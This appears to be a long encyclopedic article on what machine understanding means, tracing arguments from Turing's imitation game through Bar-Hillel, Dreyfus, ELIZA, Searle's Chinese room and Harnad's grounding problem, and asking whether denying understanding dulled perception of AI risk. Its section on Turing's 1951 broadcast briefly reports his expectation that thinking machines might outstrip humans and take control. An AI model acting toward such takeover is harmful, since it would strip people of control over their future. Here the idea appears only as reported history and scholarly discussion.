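# Definitions of machine understanding and the perception of AI risk, 1950 to 2026

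## What understanding means and why it might bear on danger

The question of machine understanding is whether, and in what sense, a computer program can understand the language it handles or the work it does. The modern argument goes back to 1950, and critics have since argued that each new generation of machines lacks understanding. A separate argument is about whether AI could cause harm on the scale of a nuclear war or worse (catastrophic risk), including harm that threatens human survival or people's control of their future (existential risk). The claim that machines do not really understand may have led people to pay less attention to these risks, and evidence can help to show whether it has.

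Most of the recent dispute concerns language models, which are programs trained to predict text that can also produce it in reply to a prompt. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the training works. Software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. From the tokens so far, the model estimates a probability for every token that might follow. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. After a great many adjustments, words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and many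 current models take in images as well as text.

### Five senses of the word

Suppose an elderly man arrives at a hospital suddenly confused. A doctor gives a language model the man's notes, blood results and heart tracing. The model outputs the correct diagnosis, which is a heart problem and not delirium, the usual explanation at his age.

Systems of roughly this kind exist. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten commercial models the records, including scans, of real inpatients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists supplied reference diagnoses for 300 cases. All ten models scored higher on average than the ward doctors' recorded diagnoses, both for accuracy and for the safety of the treatment, though rare unsafe recommendations remained a concern. Three language models did the scoring, after calibration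 against the specialists' marks.

In everyday speech, "understanding" often means the conscious experience of grasping what something means. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) give the example of a tickle. A language model can use the word, but it has no body and has never felt the sensation. Likewise, the program that diagnosed the man has never been confused or short of breath. Its correct answer is not evidence for or against this kind of understanding, because a diagnosis doesn't reveal whether the program felt anything in producing it.

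Philosophers more often have intentionality in mind, the property of being about something, as a belief is about the thing believed. The word "heart" in the program's reply is about hearts for the doctor who reads it, but the same is true of the word in a printed textbook, which gets its meaning from the people who write and read it. Philosophers dispute whether the program's words and internal states are about hearts in their own right or only get their meaning from people. The best-known argument that they only get it from people is John Searle's Chinese room of 1980, in which a person answers in Chinese by following rules but understands no Chinese.

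Grounding is the link between words and things outside language that might give the words meaning of their own. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the difficulty in 1990 with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. A learner who knows no language and has only the dictionary can look up one string of shapes and find another, but never reach anything the shapes stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière found researchers using "grounding" for five different links: from a word to its object, to sensory impressions, to other words, to a shared interpretation between speakers, or to a store of facts. MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed blood infections by searching stored medical rules, had the last of these.

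Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only the link from word to object bears on whether a system's words mean anything in themselves. They think some models trained on text alone can have this link, because training, especially with human feedback, gives their internal states the right kind of causal history with the world. They consider cameras neither necessary nor sufficient for it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) develops a related view, that people leave traces in language when they use words to refer to things, and that training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations. If these views are right, the hospital program's word "heart" could be about hearts. Many philosophers would disagree, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say that grounding alone would probably not amount to understanding.

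Functional understanding is easier to test because it is defined as the ability to draw inferences, explain an idea and apply it to new cases. The Johannesburg results are evidence that the program has it, but a right answer can also come from a shortcut. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, compare a model that takes such shortcuts to a medical student who has memorised that confused elderly patients usually have delirium, and who does well in exams until the answer depends on a heart tracing. They asked six models, most of them fairly small, 150 medical exam questions and had each model name the clinical facts behind its answer. Then they deleted those facts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3 percent of the deletions changed the answer, and the figure was lower for correct answers than for wrong ones.

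This test is harsh, because a specialist with five good reasons for a diagnosis would also stick to it after losing one. The models scored worst on the easy questions, where good reasons are plentiful. Still, the result shows that a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

Another approach is to examine how a model works internally. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that training a model to predict the next word leaves open how it makes the prediction. This is their reply to the sceptical view that a language model just counts, on a vast scale, which words tend to follow which. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. The researchers could read the state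 of the board from the model's internal activity. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the model produced moves that were legal only in the altered position, so it was using the representation to choose its moves.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish between a grasp of concepts, of facts about the current state of the world, and of principles that unify many facts. They find some evidence of each inside models, but also find that cruder shortcuts persist. Othello-GPT, for example, seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when simpler rules were enough. On this evidence, the hospital program could have functional understanding of one illness and a memorised pattern for another.

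The last demand is for a lasting self that learns. A doctor who misses a heart attack on Monday remembers it on Tuesday. In the standard design, a language model's internal numbers stay fixed after training, so the hospital program learns nothing from the patient's death unless its developers retrain it or other software keeps notes for it. The continuity objection is that such a system therefore does not really understand. It usually requires continual learning, meaning learning while in use, which the hospital program lacks in its standard form.

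Because a program can understand in one of these senses but not another, two people can agree about everything it does and still disagree about whether it understands. A similar dispute arose in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence, and more test results could not have settled that.

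### Two conclusions from one denial

The claim that a machine does not understand can lead to a reassuring inference, that it is not dangerous, or a cautionary one, that nobody should trust it or give it power. A health minister who hears that a hospital program merely predicts words may decide that it needs no special rules, while a head physician who hears the same may keep it off the wards. Mitchell and Krakauer are closer to the physician. They say that how far machines understand the world matters for how far people can trust them to drive cars or diagnose disease.

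Neither conclusion follows just from denying that a machine understands. Each needs a further premise, which depends on what "understanding" means. If it means conscious grasp, the denial has little bearing on danger, since a wrong dose does the same damage whether or not the prescriber feels anything. Krašovec (2025) similarly argues in *The AI effect today* that a machine could be intelligent without being aware of itself.

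Functional understanding is another matter. A program that could not apply ideas to new cases would be a poor instrument for any long and complicated plan, harmful plans included, so here the reassuring inference has some force. But the same weakness would make the program fail on the unusual patient, which is just what worries the physician. It makes a system less dangerous as a capable adversary and more dangerous as a trusted adviser. (Saying that the machine *does* understand is no less ambiguous. One listener will be frightened and another will hand over the ward.)

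### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Two remarks made the idea well known. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote in *Machines Who Think* that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple informal problem, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Rodney Brooks, who worked on AI at MIT, complained that "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical." Prospect's column *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) quoted Brooks's remark and already used the name "the AI effect".

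McCorduck described critics who refuse to apply a word to machines. Brooks's point was that wonder fades once something is explained, which can also happen to the people who build the machines. HPCwire (2000) had already quoted Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute saying much the same: "As soon as something works, it's no longer considered artificial intelligence." Thorpe added that a problem, once understood, becomes a field of its own. Prospect gave handwriting recognition as an example, and noted that researchers had been dropping the term AI since the late 1980s. Some of the AI effect is therefore relabelling, which is little evidence of whether anyone thinks a machine understands.

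Krašovec explains the remaining denials of machine intelligence by arguing that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness and so assume that the two go together. When a machine they are sure is not self-aware does something that seems intelligent, they resolve the conflict by denying that it is intelligent. (The opposite mistake, crediting a simple program with a mind, is called the ELIZA effect, after a chatbot of 1966.) Krašovec also claims that the denial always comes after the machine's achievement. That is too strong, because Searle published the Chinese room argument decades before any program could hold a convincing conversation in Chinese.

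### Fair and evasive revisions

A definition of understanding that changes after a machine has met it may have changed for a good reason. Four questions help to judge whether it did. Did the critic state the old criterion before a machine met it? Did the same person set the criterion and revise it? Is there some reason, apart from the machine's success, to think the old test was faulty? Does the critic name a new test that a machine could pass or fail?

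Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case in which a test was clearly faulty. BERT, an early language model, scored almost as well as humans at picking which of two statements fitted a short argument. One research group then noticed that words such as "not" helped to indicate the answer. When researchers altered the items to remove such clues, BERT did no better than guessing. This was a reason to stop treating the original test as a measure of comprehension, whatever one wanted to believe about machines.

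*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, takes the demand for a new test from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where to look, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe, by contrast, kept adding circles to their model to fit observations already made, and the circles predicted nothing new.

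The essay's example of the better kind of revision is the work of the AI researcher François Chollet. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills and published ARC, a set of puzzles to measure it. Leading programs scored around 5 percent at the time, and OpenAI's o3 model reached about 80 percent in late 2024. Two harder versions have followed, each aimed at named abilities that the previous one did not test. These versions changed Chollet's standard, but a machine could still be shown to meet it. On the version of March 2026, the models the essay lists scored under 1 percent.

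A criterion stated late is sometimes one that people already held rather than an evasion. The same essay describes a student who had friends known only online. When thinking about AI companions, the student realised that online friends would expect to meet if one of them came to town. That condition had always applied, though nobody had stated it. In cases like this, the new test matters most.

Other people who deny that machines understand propose no test, because they think no performance could settle the matter. Those who have always thought so have not changed their standard for understanding. But their denial cannot be used to predict what machines will fail to do.

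Accusing someone of moving the goalposts requires two dated statements from that person, but people speak of "the critics" as if they were one person, which makes it easy to overlook who is revising their view. In The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine*, a self-described critic holds a steady position, granting that computers keep performing feats that look like thinking but insisting that they do not think. The debate can also shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose one doctor said in 1990 that a machine able to out-diagnose a hospital ward would understand medicine, and a different doctor says in 2026 that such a machine does not.

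### What would show that denials reduced attention to risk

Deni Ellis Béchard, in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, suggests that feats which barely made the news in 2025 would have caused something like panic in the 1990s. Shifting definitions may have dulled the alarm, but people also get used to gradual change, which could have produced the same calm without any shift in definitions.

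Better evidence could come from measuring both beliefs in the same individuals. If the reassuring inference is at work, people who deny that AI understands should also show lower risk perception, meaning that they judge the danger less likely or less serious. The evidence would be stronger if people became more worried after giving up the denial. Overall trends in opinion cannot show this. McCorduck (2015), in *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event*, recalled more than fifty years in which the public called AI impossible, a joke and a threat to the human race, but we cannot tell from this whether the people who laughed were the ones who were not afraid. Even a correlation between the two beliefs in individuals would not establish which causes the other, since someone who already thinks the danger is small may adopt the denial to justify that view.

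Experiments can address that problem. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same facts about the hospital program's record and vary only the description. One group might read that the program is a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from 2021 for a system that recombines word sequences by probability without reference to meaning, and another that it understands symptoms. Researchers would then have to ask about danger and trust separately, because a reader of the "parrot" description might draw the reassuring inference that the program is harmless or the cautionary inference that it should not treat them. A single question about "attitudes to AI" would not distinguish these responses. An effect found minutes after reading might also fade within a week.

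Policy records would come closest to showing consequences. Hearing transcripts, consultation replies and official reasons for a law can show whether anyone cited machines' lack of understanding as grounds for doing less or more. Testimony from a witness is weak evidence that the argument affected policy. The evidence is much stronger if a legislator repeats the argument as a reason for dropping a clause, though the real reason may have been cost or lobbying. Dangers that officials never discussed are the hardest to study, because there may be no record of why they weren't discussed.

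## From Turing to the Chinese room, 1950 to 1990

### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to deserve discussion. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part. The machine does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

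The typing keeps voice and appearance out of the contest, but the interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's own sample questions include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet about a Scottish railway bridge. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with a store of around a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

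Much of the paper consists of replies to objections. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". Turing answered that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be that machine. He added that the same view would prevent us from knowing that other people think, but we usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

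He then described an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine objects that "nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day". When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that answered like this "an easy contrivance".

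This tests functional understanding, since the machine has to explain a choice and apply it to new cases. It cannot show whether the machine feels anything, which Jefferson had asked for. Turing accepted that consciousness was mysterious but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

Another objection came from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because nobody sees at once everything that follows from a set of instructions. He admitted that a critic would credit the surprise to the person rather than the machine.

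Turing's better reply was that programmers need not write out an adult mind if they can write something like a child's and then teach it, partly by reward and punishment. He had tried this on a small scale, without much success. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". His point was that people can give an order without knowing what it will lead to. Lovelace's remark that machines only follow orders is therefore less reassuring about human control than it can sound.

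Turing also considered an "argument from continuity in the nervous system", which is unrelated to the continuity objection about memory and a lasting self. The argument was that a digital computer, which moves in separate steps, cannot imitate a nervous system in which impulses vary smoothly and a tiny difference in one can have large effects. In reply, Turing compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that also worked with smoothly varying quantities and might give a slightly wrong value for pi. A digital computer could not predict the exact error, but it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, giving 3.14 a probability of 0.55 and the others less. An interrogator would then find the two machines very hard to tell apart. A language model picks its next token by the same sort of weighted random choice.

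Turing also noticed something close to the AI effect. He wrote that if you say a machine can do something supposedly human and then describe how, people are not much impressed, because they find the method "really rather base". At the time, machines could do very few of these things.

### The warning of 1951

One objection in the 1950 paper was that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe" that machines cannot think. Turing called this putting one's head in the sand. He said that people seldom express this view so openly, but that it affects most who consider the matter, especially intellectuals, because they take pride in thinking. He offered no evidence, but if he was right about some people, their fear led them to deny that machines could think. A survey could then find that people who deny machine thought are more worried than others.

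In May 1951 Turing gave a talk on BBC radio, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He told listeners that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" People might keep such machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel humbled as a species. He said that pigs or rats could in principle overtake us too, but that nobody worries about it because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years, and he called it "remote but not astronomically remote". In a lecture in Manchester the same year, he said more bluntly that thinking machines would soon outstrip our feeble powers and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

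Near the end of the broadcast Turing remarked that speakers on this subject customarily offered "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic, such as writing good English, that no machine could ever imitate. He refused to do so, because he believed that no such limit could be set. His remark is early testimony that people reassured audiences by saying what machines could never do. He named no speakers, however, and the comfort may have been for wounded pride as much as for fear.

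Turing returned to the BBC in January 1952 for a discussion with Jefferson and two others. About 100,000 people heard it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Several listeners complained that the speakers never defined thinking; Turing had said he saw no need to agree on a definition. Others said that computers would never be more than "a cleverly constructed mass of metal". Turing now thought it would take at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance of passing the test with no questions barred. IEEE Spectrum concludes that it is a myth that he predicted success by about 2000. But in his 1951 talk he called it probable that by the end of the century it would be extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a man's. Either he had grown more doubtful in the eight months between the broadcasts, or he had a harder test in mind.

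### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation, described a more specific limit. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, gave the example "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy called John who finds the toy box he was looking for. If "pen" can mean only a writing tool or a playpen, any reader knows that it means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit into a fountain pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out, except by a trick that would fail on the next example.

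In a 1949 memorandum that helped to start the field, Warren Weaver had suggested that a machine could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel said that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring knowledge that is not on the page. Giving a machine that knowledge would require a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even that would not be enough, because people know endlessly many things by inference. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, without having memorised any of this.

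Bar-Hillel concluded that anyone who wanted translation of human quality would have to keep a human editor to correct the machine. Two years later he went further, writing that it now seemed "quite certain" to a growing minority that the quality of unaided machine translation would "never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

For a long time, the performance of translation systems supported his view. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) collected 1,200 sentences that need common sense to translate, each with a right and a wrong version. Translation systems of the day preferred the right version 60.1 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. By 2024 results were mixed. *You, human* (Farrell, 2024) reported that Google Translate and DeepL both translated "pen" into Italian as "recinto", an enclosure,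 while the language model GPT-4 still chose the writing tool. In February 2026 Anthropic's model Claude gave the word's most likely meaning as a playpen or animal pen, "since a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen".

That last test comes from *Language models imply world models* (2026), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse. The blogger suspected that the famous example was in Claude's training data and so tried some others. When asked what "suit" meant in "what suit was the king?", Claude chose playing cards. The blogger then changed the question to "what color is the king" and said it was a translation from German. Claude pointed out that German card players use their word for colour to mean a suit. It also made mistakes, such as accepting "what soot was the king" as plausible English.

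These results refute the claim that no imaginable program could do it, but they leave open whether translation needs knowledge of the world. The Universe of Discourse argues that it does, and that Claude therefore probably has something like a model of a good part of the world. Farrell, a professional translator, thinks that the machines translate without understanding anything. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, illustrate how a program might do that. Given "He saw her duck" followed by a remark about a football, a statistical system might rate the French verb for crouching at 0.9 and the noun for the bird at 0.1, only because the verb appears more often near "football". This is Weaver's method applied to far more text. A correct translation does not show whether a given model used knowledge of the world or only statistics of this kind.

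Farrell still holds that Bar-Hillel was right, partly because John might live on a farm and have left his box in a sheep pen. But a sheep pen is also an enclosure, and Bar-Hillel had told his readers to assume that "pen" had only two meanings. Farrell also offers a new test, the Italian title of *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, which means "Brian of Nazareth". None of the three systems translated it back correctly. Bar-Hillel died in 1975, so nobody knows which part of his argument he would have given up.

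### Dreyfus and the chess program

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that the missing knowledge could be written down. He spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and compared the field to alchemy in a report the next year. He published a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. Martin and Williams (2025) reconstruct his argument in *What ChatGPT still can’t do (but we might do with it)*. Programs had early successes at simple games and puzzles because these can be solved by what Dreyfus called "counting out", or going through the possible moves and replies. Researchers then assumed that the method would scale up, but Dreyfus thought it would not, because people don't play chess that way.

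Some games have a complete rule for winning. In nim, players take turns to remove any number of matches from one of several rows, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can write the size of each row in binary and add up the columns without carrying. Always leaving a total of zero guarantees a win, so with rows of three, four and five the right opening is to take two from the row of three. Nobody has found such a rule for chess, and there are too many possible games to search them all. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that there are at least 10<sup>120</sup>. Chess programs therefore have to use rules of thumb, such as not giving up a queen for a pawn, to choose which moves to ignore.

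Rules of thumb have exceptions, and part of expertise is knowing when to break them. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later argued that only novices follow explicit rules. After thousands of hours of practice, an expert sees which moves matter but cannot turn this perception into rules for a programmer to copy.

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game at MIT to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt. In 1965 he had reported that a particular program lost one game to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. Ever since his defeat, people have said he had claimed that no computer could beat a ten-year-old, but Martin and Williams found no such statement.

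After his 1967 game against the chess program Mac Hack VI, Dreyfus called himself a "rank amateur" in his 1972 book and noted that in 1965 no program could beat even an amateur, according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017). The annotator, a chess coach, thinks "amateur" was generous. In 1997, the day after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said on television that Dreyfus had changed his mind. Dreyfus read out the old passage and said that he had always thought computers could "in principle" play at world-champion level.

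That is accurate but incomplete. The 1965 report said that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and it counted chess among these. But it also listed chess among the "uncomputable games", and Dreyfus plainly expected the rules-of-thumb approach to fail. He did not revise his criterion after losing, but his retelling left out his pessimism. Martin and Williams also point out that he had missed the possibility of a program using experts' recorded moves without anyone first turning their skill into rules, as Deep Blue did in part. Language models do something similar with what people have written.

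Other predictions attributed to Dreyfus fared worse. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked an argument that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough for ping-pong. A robot at Bell Labs was playing the game in the 1980s. By then Dreyfus was mainly criticizing the attempt to build intelligence out of symbols and rules. Dreyfus (1998), in *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, blamed the failure of that attempt on the problem of common-sense knowledge.

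Dreyfus ended his 1972 book by saying that the risk is not superintelligent computers but subintelligent human beings, meaning people who come to think of themselves as machines. He based his reassurance about computers on a claim about what they could not do, so it loses its support if machines acquire the ability by another route.

### ELIZA and Weizenbaum

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations despite having almost no knowledge. It worked from a script of keywords, patterns and reply templates. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can answer nearly any remark with a question without seeming ignorant.

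In the conversation that Weizenbaum printed, a woman types, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA scans the sentence from the left for keywords, finds none before the comma, and discards "Well". It then changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you". "My" is also a keyword, and the script lists several patterns to try when it appears. One requires a family word such as "mother", and "boyfriend" isn't on the list of family words, so that pattern fails. The next matches any sentence containing "your" and extracts the words after it, here "boyfriend made you come here". The template for this pattern puts "your" before those words, so ELIZA prints, "Your boyfriend made you come here."

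The program also stores the piece. When the woman later types only "Bullies", no keyword matches, so ELIZA fits the stored piece into another template and asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come there. The question seems insightful because the reader supplies the connection. Weizenbaum compared the method to a foreigner who understands only the words "I am" in a sentence about being unhappy and replies, "How long have you been..." followed by the sounds he heard.

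ELIZA would soon have failed Turing's oral examination because it could not explain any of its replies, but people confided in it anyway. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He was more disturbed that some psychiatrists believed it was the beginning of automatic therapy.

Weizenbaum responded to this in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that people understand one another because they have bodies, were once helpless children and have loved and lost others. A computer might become intelligent in its own way, but without that history its intelligence would be alien to human concerns. He concluded that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, such as those of judges and psychiatrists. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what a judge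 knows that we cannot tell a computer, and Weizenbaum thought that even asking this was monstrous.

This cautionary inference does not depend on the machine performing badly, because Weizenbaum thought computers should not do some jobs even if they could. ELIZA itself supports the narrower conclusion that people will trust a machine on very little evidence. Keeping computers out of those jobs would mean the work is done worse if machines turn out to be better at it, as they were at diagnosis in the Johannesburg study. Weizenbaum could reply that deciding a prison sentence takes something other than the knowledge needed for a diagnosis, but in many jobs the two are hard to separate. He also warned that governments and armies already relied on computer systems so large that nobody understood them any longer.

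### The Chinese room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, published the Chinese room thought experiment in 1980. In it, Searle, who knows no Chinese, is in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in symbols, and he uses the rule book to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are questions and the ones going out are answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he still understands no Chinese.

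His target was "strong AI", the view that running the right program is all there is to having a mind. He had no quarrel with "weak AI", the use of computer models to study the mind. Ten years later Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument as axioms:

1. Programs are formal. They handle symbols by shape, so they have syntax.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, so minds have semantics.
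3. Syntax is neither the same as semantics nor enough to produce it.

It follows that a program alone is not enough for a mind. Searle added a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds. He concluded that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's, and that it cannot get them just by running a program.

Searle regarded brains as machines that think, and he left open whether something made of other materials might think too. His conclusion is therefore narrower than the claim that machines cannot think, which people often attribute to him.

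Most of the dispute is about the third axiom. Searle says in one place that the room demonstrates it and in another that he takes it as a logical truth. If it is a logical truth, the room only illustrates it, and someone who thinks that enough syntax of the right kind *is* semantics has no reason to accept it. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland accused him of begging the question for roughly this reason. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and decides that light cannot be electromagnetic. They suggested that one man with a rule book may likewise be too slow and small to show us understanding. Searle answered that electromagnetic waves have physical effects that science can investigate, while symbols as such have none. He added that the same symbols could stand for moves in a chess game or for stock-market predictions.

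According to the systems reply, the man does not understand Chinese but the whole room does, including the book and the baskets. Searle answers by having the man memorise everything and work outdoors, so that the whole system is inside him, and he still doesn't understand. But a system inside the man could have properties that he lacks. An emulated games console can crash while the laptop running it works perfectly, although everything in the console is inside the laptop. In the same way, a mind produced by the memorised program might understand Chinese while the man did not. This objection shows only that Searle's thought experiment doesn't rule out understanding, and gives no reason to think that the system understands.

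The robot reply is that a computer could understand if it were inside a robot with cameras and arms, which would give its symbols the right connections with things in the world. In the 1980 paper, Searle said that anyone who makes this reply has already given up strong AI by accepting that symbols alone are not enough. He then imagined himself in the computer's place inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera and some of those he passes out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and the symbols still mean nothing to him.

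The brain-simulator reply imagines a program that copies the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron. Searle answered it in 1980 by imagining a man who opens and shuts valves in a system of water pipes laid out like the brain's connections. He said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In the later article he compared such a program to a perfect simulation of a stomach, which would not digest a pizza. He also addressed neural networks, from which today's language models descend, by replacing the one man with a gymnasium full of men who speak only English. The comparison with digestion is persuasive if understanding is a physical product, like stomach acid. Defenders of AI think understanding is more like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform.

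The last of the four, the other-minds reply, is close to Turing's answer to Jefferson. According to this reply, we judge that other people understand Chinese from what they say and do, so we should judge the machine in the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He added that the sciences of the mind presuppose that minds exist, just as physics presupposes physical objects. This answers the general doubt about other people's minds, but it helps less when we want to know whether an unfamiliar machine understands and have little evidence besides its behaviour.

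Searle grants the machine perfect performance from the start, since the man in the room passes the Turing test. No later achievement, such as diagnosing patients or proving theorems, could therefore refute his argument. He agreed with AI researchers that critics who name some special human ability, such as falling in love or having a sense of humour, move the goalposts whenever a program catches up. His own complaint was that the computer "is not playing that game". Searle's critics can still attack his axioms, but they need an argument about meaning to do it.

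A rule book good enough to answer any question in Chinese could also be used to write fraudulent letters or plan a military campaign. In the 1990 article, Searle did not present the Chinese room argument as a reason to worry either less or more about AI, but in 2014 he used it against warnings of superintelligence.

### Block's machine and Harnad's problem

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test but, he said, would have the intelligence of a toaster. Its programmers list every typed conversation that could take place in an hour and keep those in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line.

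Nobody could build Block's machine. There are about 10<sup>1431</sup> possible strings of 1,000 characters using 26 letters and a space, and only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Turing and his colleague Max Newman had already discussed a version of the idea in the 1952 broadcast, and said that such a search might take "thousands of millions of years", as IEEE Spectrum reports. This is a good enough answer in practice, because any real machine that talks well must be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations. But Block's argument was about what intelligence means. If even one possible machine could pass the test without thinking, then intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers.

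Evidence about a machine's internal workings can be relevant to Block's objection, but not to Searle's. Othello-GPT, for instance, chooses moves using an internal representation of the board, which Block's machine lacks. Searle would still consider this symbol manipulation.

Stevan Harnad accepted Searle's point about bare symbols but treated it as a problem to solve. In his 1990 paper, the source of the Chinese-Chinese dictionary example, he asked how the meanings of symbols could be part of the system and not merely in the heads of its users. He called this the symbol grounding problem and sketched a solution. The machine first needs copies of what its senses receive, such as camera images of horses. Harnad proposed neural networks for learning, from many examples, which features reliably distinguish horses from everything else. The word "horse" is then attached to the ability to recognise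 horses, and "stripes" is grounded in the same way. New words can be defined by combining grounded ones, so a machine told that a zebra is a horse with stripes should recognise the first zebra it sees.

An engineer can build such a machine and test whether it does. Searle's answer to the robot reply seems to apply here too, since a man inside the machine could handle the symbols without knowing that they referred to zebras. Harnad disagreed, arguing that turning light into signals is a physical process, not symbol handling, so the man would not be doing everything that the machine does.

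## Chess, common-sense tests and the first dispute over superintelligence, 1990 to 2019

### Hofstadter and Deep Blue

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about logic, art and minds that won a Pulitzer Prize. He ended one chapter with ten questions about AI and his speculative answers, which he said might change. One question was whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone. Hofstadter answered no. He thought a program might one day beat everyone at chess, but that it would not be only a chess player. It would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person, and it might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. His reason was that real intelligence needs the ability to "jump out of the system", or step back from a task and think about the task itself.

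IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess. Like the programs that Dreyfus had criticised, it searched through possible moves and replies. It scored the positions it reached on factors such as material and the safety of the king, and chose its move on the basis that the opponent would always make the reply that was worst for Deep Blue. If a knight move could lead to a score of +3 or −5, depending on the reply, and a bishop move to +1 or 0, it would move the bishop, because the worst possible score would then be 0 instead of −5. In 1997, it examined about 200 million positions per second.

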